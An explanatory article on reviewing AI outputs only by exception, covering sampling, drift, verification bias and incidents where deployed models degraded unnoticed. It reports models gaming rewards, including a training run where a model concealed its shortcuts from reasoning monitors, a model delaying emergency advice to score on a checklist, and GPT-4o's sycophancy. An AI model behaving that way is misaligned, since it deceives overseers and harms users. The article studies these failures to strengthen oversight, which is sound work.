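# Sampling, trend review and periodic audits when AI outputs are reviewed only by exception

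## What does it mean to review AI outputs by exception?

In exception-first review, an AI system's outputs go through by default, and people look only at the few that a rule, a score or another model has flagged. These flagged outputs are called exceptions. The rest count as approved, although nobody has read them. This approach suits work in which AI produces many similar items, such as replies to customers, notes of medical appointments or changes to software.

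The running example is an organisation whose AI system writes 50,000 replies to customers a week. The flagging rules stop 1,000 of them for staff to read, and the other 49,000 go out. At the start, 200 of the 49,000 unflagged replies each week contain an error, and twenty-six weeks later 700 do.

Two other arrangements help to explain review by exception. Under approval before release, a person must read and approve every output before it takes effect. A doctor who reads and signs each letter before it goes to the patient can stop an error before it does harm, but has to read everything. Under review after the fact, outputs take effect at once and people examine them later. Some harm may have happened by then, but the reviewers can see patterns that no single output shows. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between real-time oversight,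 where for example a radiologist corrects one AI-generated report, and systemic oversight, where a developer watches for changes across many cases and eventually retrains the system. Exception-first review provides real-time oversight of the 1,000 flagged replies, but the other 49,000 get neither kind unless the organisation adds something.

### Errors, flags and drift in a spell-checked letter

Anyone who relies on a spell-checker already reviews by exception. Suppose a letter of 1,000 words contains 20 wrong ones, an error rate of 2%. The spell-checker underlines 18 words, and the writer looks only at those. Fifteen are real mistakes. The other three are surnames missing from the dictionary, and these are false alarms, or flags on items with nothing wrong. The remaining five mistakes are missed errors, which the spell-checker doesn't underline because each is a correctly spelled word, such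 as "form" typed for "from".

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that a checker detects, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The missed-error rate, which lawyers who review documents call the elusion rate, is the share of approved items that contain an error, here 5 of the 982 words without an underline, or about 0.5%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either figure when errors are rare. A checker that underlined nothing would be right on 980 of the 1,000 words but have a sensitivity of zero. The writer cannot work out the sensitivity or the missed-error rate from the underlined words alone, so somebody has to read at least some of the rest.

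In the running example, the missed-error rate rises from 200 in 49,000 (about 0.4%) to 700 in 49,000 (about 1.4%). Such a change over time is called drift. Drift can be gradual or sudden, and it includes changes in a system's inputs, its behavior and its error rate. The letter-writer might see drift after switching from typing to dictation. Dictation software spells every word correctly but sometimes picks the wrong one, so mistakes can increase while the number of underlined words stays the same.

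### From the manager's desk to the laboratory

Review by exception is older than computers. In *Shop Management*, first published in 1903, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) described a business manager "fairly swamped" by paperwork, who initials every letter and report in the belief that this keeps him in touch. Taylor's remedy was the "exception principle", under which the manager should get only condensed reports that always include comparisons with earlier figures. An assistant should go through all of them first and point out departures from past averages or from the standard, both especially good and especially bad. This would free the manager to work on policy and judge the people in important positions, which Taylor considered the proper work of the post.

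In Taylor's version, the reports covered every part of the business, and an assistant read all of them. Exception-first review of AI also frees the manager's time, but it replaces the assistant with software that flags outputs one at a time. The comparison with past averages is lost unless somebody deliberately restores it.

Medical laboratories have for years used a stricter version of review by exception, called autoverification. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) defines it as a process in which software accepts or rejects each test result for automatic delivery to the patient's data file, using criteria the laboratory has set in advance. CLSI reaffirmed its guideline, *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (2019), without changes in June 2025.

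One university hospital in Çanakkale, Türkiye, shows how such flags work in practice. Its biochemistry laboratory handles about 270,000 tests a month, and Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, sets out the rules. They all run at once, and a single breach sends the result to a specialist together with the name of the rule. Some rules are plain logic. Direct bilirubin is one part of total bilirubin, so if the part comes out larger than the whole, something has gone wrong. Others are statistical. The "delta check" compares a result with the same patient's previous one, if there is one from the past 90 days, and flags any percentage change larger than

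RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVw²)

where CVa is the variation that the analyser itself introduces and CVw is the normal variation within one person. The √2 is there because both measurements carry both kinds of variation, and the 1.96 sets the limit so that chance alone would exceed it about one time in twenty. For sodium, which the body holds steady, the limit is 5%. For C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that swings widely, it is 95.1%.

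Under these rules, 71% of results went out with no human check. Only 21% of blood tubes did, because one tube is used for several tests and a specialist steps in if any of them breaks a rule. Other laboratories have reported rates similar to the 71%. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports an average pass rate of about 79% for 83,699 clotting samples in the second half of 2017.

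Banks and insurers call much the same thing straight-through processing. A payment or a claim runs from receipt to settlement without manual handling unless a rule stops it, for example because the amount is unusual or the account details do not match.

These precedents support exception-first review of AI less than they seem to. In the laboratories, a rule still holds back a fifth or more of the samples or results, compared with 2% of the replies in the running example. The Turkish laboratory also tests the analysers separately with quality-control measurements, and a failed control halts automatic release even when the patients' results look normal. In addition, a sodium level can be checked against a range, but no such range exists for a paragraph written by a language model. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that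 an open-ended question has no single correct answer to compare the paragraph with.

### Managing agents, drafting notes

The phrase has come back almost unchanged in software development. On 16 July 2026 Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted "Steps of AI Adoption" on X, for organisations that hand work to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) summarises the upper steps. At step 3 the development process runs automatically and people manage it only by exception, with automatic reviews and control over the agents' inputs as guardrails. At step 4 hundreds to thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4".

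Anthropic is more cautious in its account of how it secures its own software development, saying that reviews and approvals still have humans in the loop, though agents also drive them. Both descriptions can be true, because a human in the loop may read every change or only the few that a tool has flagged. Osmani uses similar language to Cherny's in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, where "management by exception" describes the latest of three eras of working with agents. In that era, software dispatches the work across many agents and people mostly step in when things go wrong.

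One vendor's clinical documentation system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Abou Mrad and colleagues observe that clinicians cannot review text at that pace, so developers use a second model, an AI judge, to grade the notes against written criteria. The judge's score may send a note to a clinician or trigger a revision before the clinician sees the draft. A clinician may still look at every note, so this is not necessarily exception-first review. But where the score decides which notes get reviewed, Abou Mrad and colleagues treat the judge as shaping the workflow, even if a clinician makes every correction.

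They also give an example of a missed error. An AI scribe's note omits the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns. The judge's criteria do not cover follow-up instructions, so the note gets a passing score and enters the record without the warning.

The choice of flagging rule matters at least as much as the diligence of the people who read the exceptions. A practitioner's blog post, jedi.be's *ai manager styles from full visibility to pure outcomes*, argues that when coding agents decide for themselves when to call for help, their supervisor has delegated both the work and the judgment about when to be involved. It recommends returning to review of every action for security-sensitive code and letting agents run overnight on low-stakes internal tools. An organisation can therefore review some of its AI outputs by exception and others in full.

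### Why organisations choose it

One reason to review by exception is that it takes much less time. If a reply takes two minutes to read, 50,000 replies take about 1,670 hours, or a full working week for about 42 people. The 1,000 flagged replies take about 33 hours, which is less than one person's working week.

Software teams face the same sum with faster growth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Security teams are sized for the output of human programmers, so when agents multiply that output, either the queue for review builds up or code ships under-reviewed, as Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* puts the dilemma. (SDLC is the software development lifecycle, the path from plan to running product.)

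There are signs that some places have already reached the second outcome without deciding to. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that code output had risen while the number of human review comments per line had fallen. The rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read closely and have nothing to add, but the testimony they collected also suggests that people are reading less closely. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

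Exception-first review should be compared with its realistic alternative, which is often a tired person who clicks "approve" 50,000 times and misses errors too. Gaube and colleagues note that human overseers can fail to detect inaccurate outputs, and that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Gillen, in *Albertson's Agentic Leverage Curve*, lists "approval fatigue" as the typical failure when a person watches every step an agent takes. This is an observation from practice, and Gillen does not measure how many errors reviewers miss because of fatigue. Still, a reviewer probably reads the ten-thousandth reply of the week less carefully than the first.

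Flags also direct reviewers' attention to where the errors are, provided the rules are good. In the spell-checked letter, 15 of the 18 underlined words were wrong, against 5 of the other 982, so checking an underlined word was about 160 times as likely to find a mistake as checking one of the others. A rule also applies the same standard all day, whereas Çinpolat describes checking laboratory results by hand as subjective and heavily dependent on experience, in a field short of specialists.

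Reviewing by exception can save less time than one might expect. After the Turkish laboratory switched to automatic release, the median time to a verified result fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones, and the share of results that overran the laboratory's time limits fell from 6.4% to 5.8%. Çinpolat compared one month before the change with an equivalent month after it. This is a reasonable way to measure delay, but turnaround times don't measure whether the released results were correct.

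The whole case for exception-first review has the same gap. Volume, fatigue and the concentration of errors are good reasons to read the 1,000 flagged replies carefully, but they are no reason to believe that the other 49,000 are fine, or that unflagged replies will still be fine in six months.

### Three safeguards

Organisations can add three kinds of check for the part that nobody reads.

- **Random sampling.** People read approved outputs drawn by chance, with known probabilities, and project the error rate they find onto the outputs they did not read.
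- **Trend review.** Staff regularly compare a measure of quality with a fixed baseline, under rules that separate a real change from chance.
- **Deep audits.** People who do not run the system examine it thoroughly on a schedule, along with its outputs and its flagging rules.

Sampling has to include approved outputs because, as Abou Mrad and colleagues argue, a judge cannot refer failures that it does not recognise. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial of automatic release in which two senior technologists rechecked 151 of the 4,540 thyroid test results that had passed and found no missed errors. With a sample of that size, the missed-error rate could still be as high as about 2%, which is higher than the rate in the running example even after its 26 weeks of decline.

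Trend review restores the comparison with past averages that Taylor assigned to the assistant. Deep audits can cover the staff as well as the system. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI laboratories, in which the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to independent auditors without AI help.

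## Why can quality fall while the number of exceptions stays the same?

The number of flagged outputs depends on how many errors an AI system makes and what share of them the flagging rule catches. If errors become more common while the rule catches a smaller share, the number of flagged outputs can stay the same, as it does in the running example.

At the start, the 50,000 replies a week contain 500 errors. The rule flags 300 of these, along with 700 replies without errors.

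| Start | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Correct | 700 | 48,800 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

Then the system begins to make a new kind of mistake. Suppose the company shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, but a growing number of the system's replies still give it as 30. By week 26 there are 500 of these errors a week on top of the old 500. The rule flags none of the new ones, because the replies are polite and fluent and contain nothing that triggers it.

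| Week 26 | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 700 | 48,300 | 49,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 49,000 | 50,000 |

The "Flagged" column is the same in both tables. Staff still read 1,000 replies a week and find 300 errors, which takes about 33 hours. But the rule's sensitivity has halved, from 60% (300 of 500 errors) to 30% (300 of 1,000). Total errors doubled, while missed errors more than tripled, from 200 to 700, because all 500 additional errors were in unflagged replies, which nobody reads.

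In practice, the rule would probably catch some errors of a new kind. But if it caught one in ten, the queue would grow only from 1,000 to 1,050, and reviewers could easily attribute the increase to a busy week.

### What people can learn from the flagged replies

Let E be the number of errors, s the sensitivity of the rule and B the number of false alarms. Then

flags = s × E + B

Staff who read the flagged replies learn that B is 700 and s × E is 300, but they cannot work out s and E separately. The product is 300 both at the start (0.6 × 500) and at week 26 (0.3 × 1,000). In principle, the same queue could occur with a sensitivity anywhere from 0.6%, if all 49,000 approved replies were wrong, to 100%, if they were all correct.

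Reviewing flagged items measures false alarms but not missed errors. It gives the positive predictive value, the share of flags that turn out to be right, which is 30% here. This helps a team make a rule less wasteful, but relying on it alone can do damage, because a rule that flagged only the ten most blatant errors each week would be right every time and would miss the other 490.

### Biopsies and bail

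Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. The patients who have a biopsy to settle whether they have a disease are mostly those whose screening test was abnormal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Seventy-five of them have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer.

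Counting only the biopsied patients overstates the scan's sensitivity, because the biopsies covered three-quarters of the abnormal scans but only a tenth of the normal ones. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans (50/75 × 100) and 50 among the 400 normal ones (5/40 × 400), so the corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The same correction raises the scan's specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears, from 58% to 91%.

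The researchers Begg and Greenes devised this correction, which assumes that the biopsied patients in each group resemble the others in that group. It also needs biopsies from some patients with normal scans. Exception-first review checks no unflagged outputs, so the running example has 0/0 where the medical example has 5/40, and there is no rate to scale up.

Checking only a handful of cases doesn't help much either. In Cronin and Vickers' example, if the 40 biopsies had found one missed cancer instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 77%. They also describe a real study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases among the women it checked, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

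Researchers have often overlooked the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites several reviews, including one that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. These reviews are decades old, and practice may have improved since. Still, the researchers in those studies had set out to measure a test's accuracy, and a customer service department with a queue to clear is less likely to spot the problem.

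*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone decides who gets the reference test, but not if other information about the patient plays a part. The positive predictive value of 30% for the replies is therefore sound as long as staff read every flagged reply or choose among them at random. If they run short of time and open the ones that look worst, the figure will be too high.

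Machine learning researchers call this problem selective labels, a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses bail as its main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, no one can find out whether that defendant would have turned up in court or committed another crime if released. A model trained on past cases therefore learns only from the people whom judges chose to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem as the difference between P(Y = 1 | X) and P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). For the replies, Y = 1 means that a reply contains an error, X is all the information the software has about the reply, and D = 1 means that the rule flagged it. The company wants to know how likely any reply is to contain an error,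 but it can only estimate this for flagged replies from its records.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists laboratory testing, hiring, financial auditing and social media moderation among the fields where the problem occurs. The problem also makes it harder to replace a decision system with a better one, because the data for comparing the two come from the existing system, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

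A company that reviews by exception can check its decisions more easily than a court or a doctor can, though. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and nobody wants to give biopsies to hundreds of healthy people. An approved reply stays in the log, where someone can read it in two minutes.

### When the number of flags falls

The number of flags can fall because the system has improved or because the rule is catching a smaller share of its errors. Suppose flags drop from 1,000 to 800 a week, and staff find 240 errors among the 800. Two situations could produce these figures. The system may have improved and now make 400 errors, of which the rule still catches 60%, so 160 get through, fewer than before. Or it may now make 1,000 errors, of which the rule catches 24%, so 760 get through.

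Prove AI, which sells software for making AI auditable, describes this problem in finance departments. These departments use software that matches bank statements against the company's own books and sends staff only the items that don't match. If the matching gets better, fewer items reach the staff, the queue clears faster and the end of the month is less stressful. The same can happen if the business changes and the software's rules no longer fit it. Prove AI has a commercial interest in the problem and offers no data on how often each case occurs, but the arithmetic above supports its argument.

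One simple precaution is to track which kinds of flags come in as well as how many. If the same few rules account for a growing share of the queue while the business is visibly changing, the rules may be catching a narrower range of errors than they used to. This would not have worked in the running example, because the old errors keep triggering the same rules in the same proportions. Someone would have had to remember the new returns policy and ask why no flag ever involved it.

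Some flagging rules produce a steady count by design. If software scores every reply and flags the worst-scoring 2%, there will be 1,000 flags a week whether the system makes 500 errors or 5,000. Reviewers might notice that more of the flagged replies are wrong, but only if the new errors get bad scores.

### Where the new errors come from

The simplest cause is a change in the incoming work. The AI system and the rule may be unchanged since launch, while customers ask about a product that did not exist then. Prove AI gives examples from finance: a company buys another firm with its own bookkeeping habits, a payment network fills in a reference field differently, or a new product creates a type of transaction that no rule covers. In hospitals, Abou Mrad and colleagues note, a shift in the mix of patients affects both the system that writes the notes and the AI judge that grades them. The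 same shift can therefore cause errors in the notes and keep the judge from catching them.

Organisations and their suppliers also change the system itself by updating the model, rewording its prompt or giving it new tools. Anthropic has traced drops in the quality of its Claude models to changes it made. If a model acts as the judge that flags outputs, changes can disrupt the flagging just as easily. Abou Mrad and colleagues count any update to the underlying model as a new version of the judge, even if the product name stays the same. They cite an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which a judge had to confirm or reject suspected errors. Changing only the judge's instruction raised the share it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. With a swing that large, the number of flags can depend more on the wording of the instruction than on the quality of the notes.

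Exception rules can also change too little. Prove AI argues that people usually define an exception once, when the system goes live, and partly to keep the queue manageable for the staff they have. This is reasonable at the time, but the definition then has no owner and no review date, whereas banks review their statistical models on a schedule. Written criteria for AI judges can have gaps from the start, because the people writing them, Abou Mrad and colleagues observe, may drift towards what reviewers can label reliably and leave out what is harder to define.

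Blind spots that the system shares with its flagger are harder to fix by effort alone. If the model that writes the replies and the model that checks them both use the old returns policy, the replies will offer 30-day returns and the checker won't flag them. Adding another checker may not help. Suppose the company buys a second flagging model that also catches 60% of the original 500 errors. If the two models' misses were independent, 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4) would get past both, and missed errors would fall from 200 to 80, but if both models miss the same errors, the total will stay at 200.

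Evidence suggests that AI judges often make some of the same mistakes. In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's doctors, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, the judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians. Panels of several models agreed with the physicians no more than the best single judge did. Many judges also seem to share certain weaknesses, such as difficulty noticing what a text leaves out.

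### Learning only from the exceptions

People have reviewed only the 1,000 flagged replies, so those are the obvious data for retraining the flagging model. They include 300 errors of familiar kinds and 700 false alarms, but no examples of the returns mistake. After retraining, the model will flag fewer correct replies and the queue will shrink, but replies with the returns mistake will still go out unreviewed.

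*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this loop mathematically for cases such as loans. A lender's model scores each applicant, and the lender sees repayment outcomes only for applicants whose scores reach a threshold. Each version of the model thus determines which data the next version will learn from. The paper calls training on the accepted cases alone the "naive solution".

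The problem can get worse if the company trains the writing system on approved replies as examples of good work. At week 26, that would add 700 errors a week to the training data, all marked as correct.

A team can cause the same problem without retraining anything. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a team that tries twenty prompts and keeps the one an AI judge scores highest is favouring whatever errors the judge misses. They describe a study in which a model earned points for each item it covered on a checklist for good medical answers. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as telling the patient to call emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that had not been used in training. The study did not measure harm to patients, and much of the research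 in this area is still in preprints.

### Google's training run

Google published a small but well-measured case of training that suppressed the visible signs of a problem in October 2026, when it set out its approach to safety for the Gemini 4 Argon model in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) and a longer report. Current models write out their thinking before they answer, and people or software can read it for signs of trouble. In the run that Google analysed, the training put direct pressure on this written reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a program pass its tests without fixing the fault.

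Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

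A count of suspicious words in this run would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse, so the count had stopped working as a measure of change. Reading the reasoning was still useful, because the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run.

These figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they do not show that systems in everyday use learn to avoid flags. A customer service system that nobody retrains cannot learn to do this. The comparison becomes relevant once an organisation penalises flags in training, or picks new versions of a system by how few flags they produce.

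### Reviewers who get used to it

Reviewers' standards can also slip. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how engineers kept finding damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after flights that had otherwise gone well. They examined the damage, judged it an acceptable risk, and after enough flights came to expect it. On a cold morning a seal failed, and seven people died. Vaughan argued that people had mostly followed the rules, but what they considered normal had shifted gradually.

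Someone reviewing flagged replies could also come to accept errors. Suppose the system often promises an answer "within 24 hours" when the real wait is three days. In the first month the reviewer corrects it every time. By the fourth month the reviewer is used to it, has seen nobody fired over it, and clicks "approve". The weekly count of errors found in the queue might then drop from 300 to 250 even though the replies haven't changed. A supervisor who sees the drop may conclude that the flagging rule is too strict and loosen it, and then those replies go out unreviewed.

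The parallel with *Challenger* has limits. NASA's engineers saw the damaged seals, but nobody has seen the 700 missed errors, so nobody can have got used to them. Vaughan's work is also a detailed history of one organisation. It gives good reason to think that standards can slip in this way, but it doesn't estimate how fast this would happen among people who review AI outputs.

### Wouldn't customers complain?

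Customer complaints can reveal some of the bad replies. Customers know their own circumstances, can notice problems that the flagging rule misses, and cost nothing to recruit. Gaube and colleagues give patients' reports a formal role in their scheme for overseeing AI, where a hospital's compliance officer could use them to order that a model be retrained.

Whether complaints would reveal the decline depends largely on what share of the people who get a wrong reply complain about it. Suppose the company receives 250 complaints a week on all subjects, and that number typically varies by about 16 in either direction by chance. If 2% of the wrong replies sent lead to a complaint, the rise in missed errors from 200 to 700 a week adds only 10 weekly complaints over half a year, and nobody will notice. If 20% do, it adds 100, and somebody probably will. These percentages are made up, and a company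 can't work out its own if it has never checked its approved replies.

Complaints are also a selective sample, because customers choose what to report. They will complain about a refund that was too small but seldom about one that was too large. They also cannot complain about an omission they don't know about, like the patient whose notes left out the warning about chest pain.

A reply counted as correct because nobody complained has been checked less rigorously than the flagged replies, which a person has read. Medicine calls this differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the X-ray examination that served as the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. According to the same review, if the patients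 who test positive get the better reference test, the test will look more accurate than it is, both at finding disease and at ruling it out.

Complaints also take time to arrive. Prove AI makes this point about corrections in accounting, where the delays are long and irregular. A flat correction rate there may mean that no errors are escaping or that nobody has found them yet. Someone also has to record the failures. Prove AI cites a 2026 KPMG survey of just over a thousand senior finance leaders, in which only 29% said they formally track where their use of AI fails.

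Customers would notice the returns mistake because it costs them money. But a customer who has been promised 30 days has no reason to complain when the reply arrives. The customer complains three weeks later, when the company refuses the parcel, and by then the system has sent the same promise to many other people.

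## How have deployed AI systems got worse before their operators noticed?

In the best-documented cases, users' complaints played a large part in alerting the operators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of periods when their deployed models got worse, and each time the company's own tests had shown little or nothing wrong.

These cases document detection failures at companies that employ many specialists in testing models. They are not trials of exception-first review, because neither company describes a system in which staff read only flagged outputs, and nobody compared one way of reviewing with another.

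Three of the accounts cover seven separate changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains an update to GPT-4o, a model ChatGPT used at the time.

| Change | Affected | Live from | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
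|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | 5 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept 2025 | 30 |
| Anthropic: stray characters in answers | Some requests to three models | 25 Aug 2025 | 2 Sept 2025 | 8 |
| Anthropic: faulty choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 Aug 2025 | 4 to 12 Sept 2025 | 10 to 18 |
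| Anthropic: less reasoning by default | Claude Code users who kept the default | 4 Mar 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 34 |
| Anthropic: lost reasoning | Claude Code sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 |
| Anthropic: limit on answer length | Claude Code users | 16 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 4 |
| OpenAI: sycophantic update | ChatGPT users of GPT-4o | 24 Apr 2025 | 29 Apr 2025 | 5 |

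### Three faults at once

Anthropic was setting up servers for a version of Sonnet 4 that could take in much longer texts. At first, a small share of ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, and the misrouted share rose sharply. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so a person whose first request went to the wrong server usually stayed there, while other people saw nothing unusual.

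The stray characters came from a configuration error. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anyone who read an affected output could spot the fault, but few outputs had it.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks from the most likely ones. The third fault was in the software that finds those words. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that the most likely word was sometimes left out, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the deeper fault. Whether the fault appeared depended on things like the number of requests in a batch and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

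Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, had engineers do spot checks, and released new versions to small "canary" groups of users first. The evaluations did not pick up what users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and partly because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

By rough arithmetic, a benchmark score might barely have changed. Suppose misrouting spoiled one in five of the answers it touched. The overall share of good answers would then fall by 0.16 percentage points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16%. If a model usually gets 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 points. The fault would have been too small to detect for more than three weeks and noticeable only near its peak. Even then,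 the benchmark would have detected it only if its questions passed through the same faulty routing as users' requests. They may not have, since Anthropic later decided to run evaluations continuously on its live systems to catch such faults.

The first complaints came in early August and looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic began investigating late in the month, once the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the spike with that day's change to the servers. On 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began, Anthropic reported on its status page that it had resolved two of the issues (*Model output quality*, 2025).

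Anthropic had acknowledged part of the trouble earlier, in a notice about 56.5 hours of worse output from Opus 4.1 in late August. Willison, who quotes the notice in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found it notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. This makes the delay easier to understand, since a company that gets such complaints all the time has good reason to wait for a clearer pattern, though a real fault can spread in the meantime.

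### When engineers may not read the outputs

Anthropic also says its own privacy rules were an obstacle. They limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations with Claude, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. The rules protect users, but they also kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

An operator in this position mainly sees the outputs that users choose to send in. These can be enough to diagnose a fault, but they can't show how common it is.

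Operators can partly work around this problem. They can run their own test questions through the live system, which involves nobody's private data. They can use software to count things in the outputs without a person reading them, although someone has to know what to count. Users can also choose to share a conversation, for instance with the feedback commands in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

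The company in the running example can probably read the replies it sent to its own customers, within the limits of data-protection law. A software supplier that writes replies or medical notes for its clients may not be able to read them. Anyone who plans to sample approved outputs should first find out which ones they can read, because a sample that leaves out the confidential cases provides no evidence about those cases.

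### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The first of the 2026 changes was deliberate. Claude Code has an "effort" setting that controls how long the model reasons before answering, and at high effort it sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with far less waiting, so the company made it the default and said so in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and after five weeks the company reversed the decision. Anthropic knew from its tests that results would get slightly worse, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

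An ordinary bug in Claude Code caused the model to lose its earlier reasoning. Claude Code keeps this reasoning so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away, but their code cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive.

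That code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The company took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

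The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets before the user's own. It limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers tested the effect of each line by removing it and running a wider set of evaluations. On one evaluation, this line was linked to a 3% drop. A drop on one evaluation among many is weak evidence, because it often happens by chance, but this one appeared in both of the models they tested, and removing a line takes almost no effort.

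Anthropic doesn't say what share of sessions each change affected. It began looking into complaints in early March, but at first the problems didn't show up in its evaluations or when its staff used the product.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, measured a decline by auditing 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes the company found. Session files are better evidence than complaints in one respect, because they also record work that nobody complained about.

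InfoQ also quotes a Reddit user who said that people notice a drop in quality when they use the tool interactively, but that in automated pipelines drops are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". The 49,000 approved replies in the running example are much closer to the automated case. Claude Code's users were programmers watching the tool work, and it still took weeks to establish what had gone wrong.

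### An update that testers liked

OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, because the people who rated the faulty outputs liked them. An update that month made GPT-4o sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

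The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

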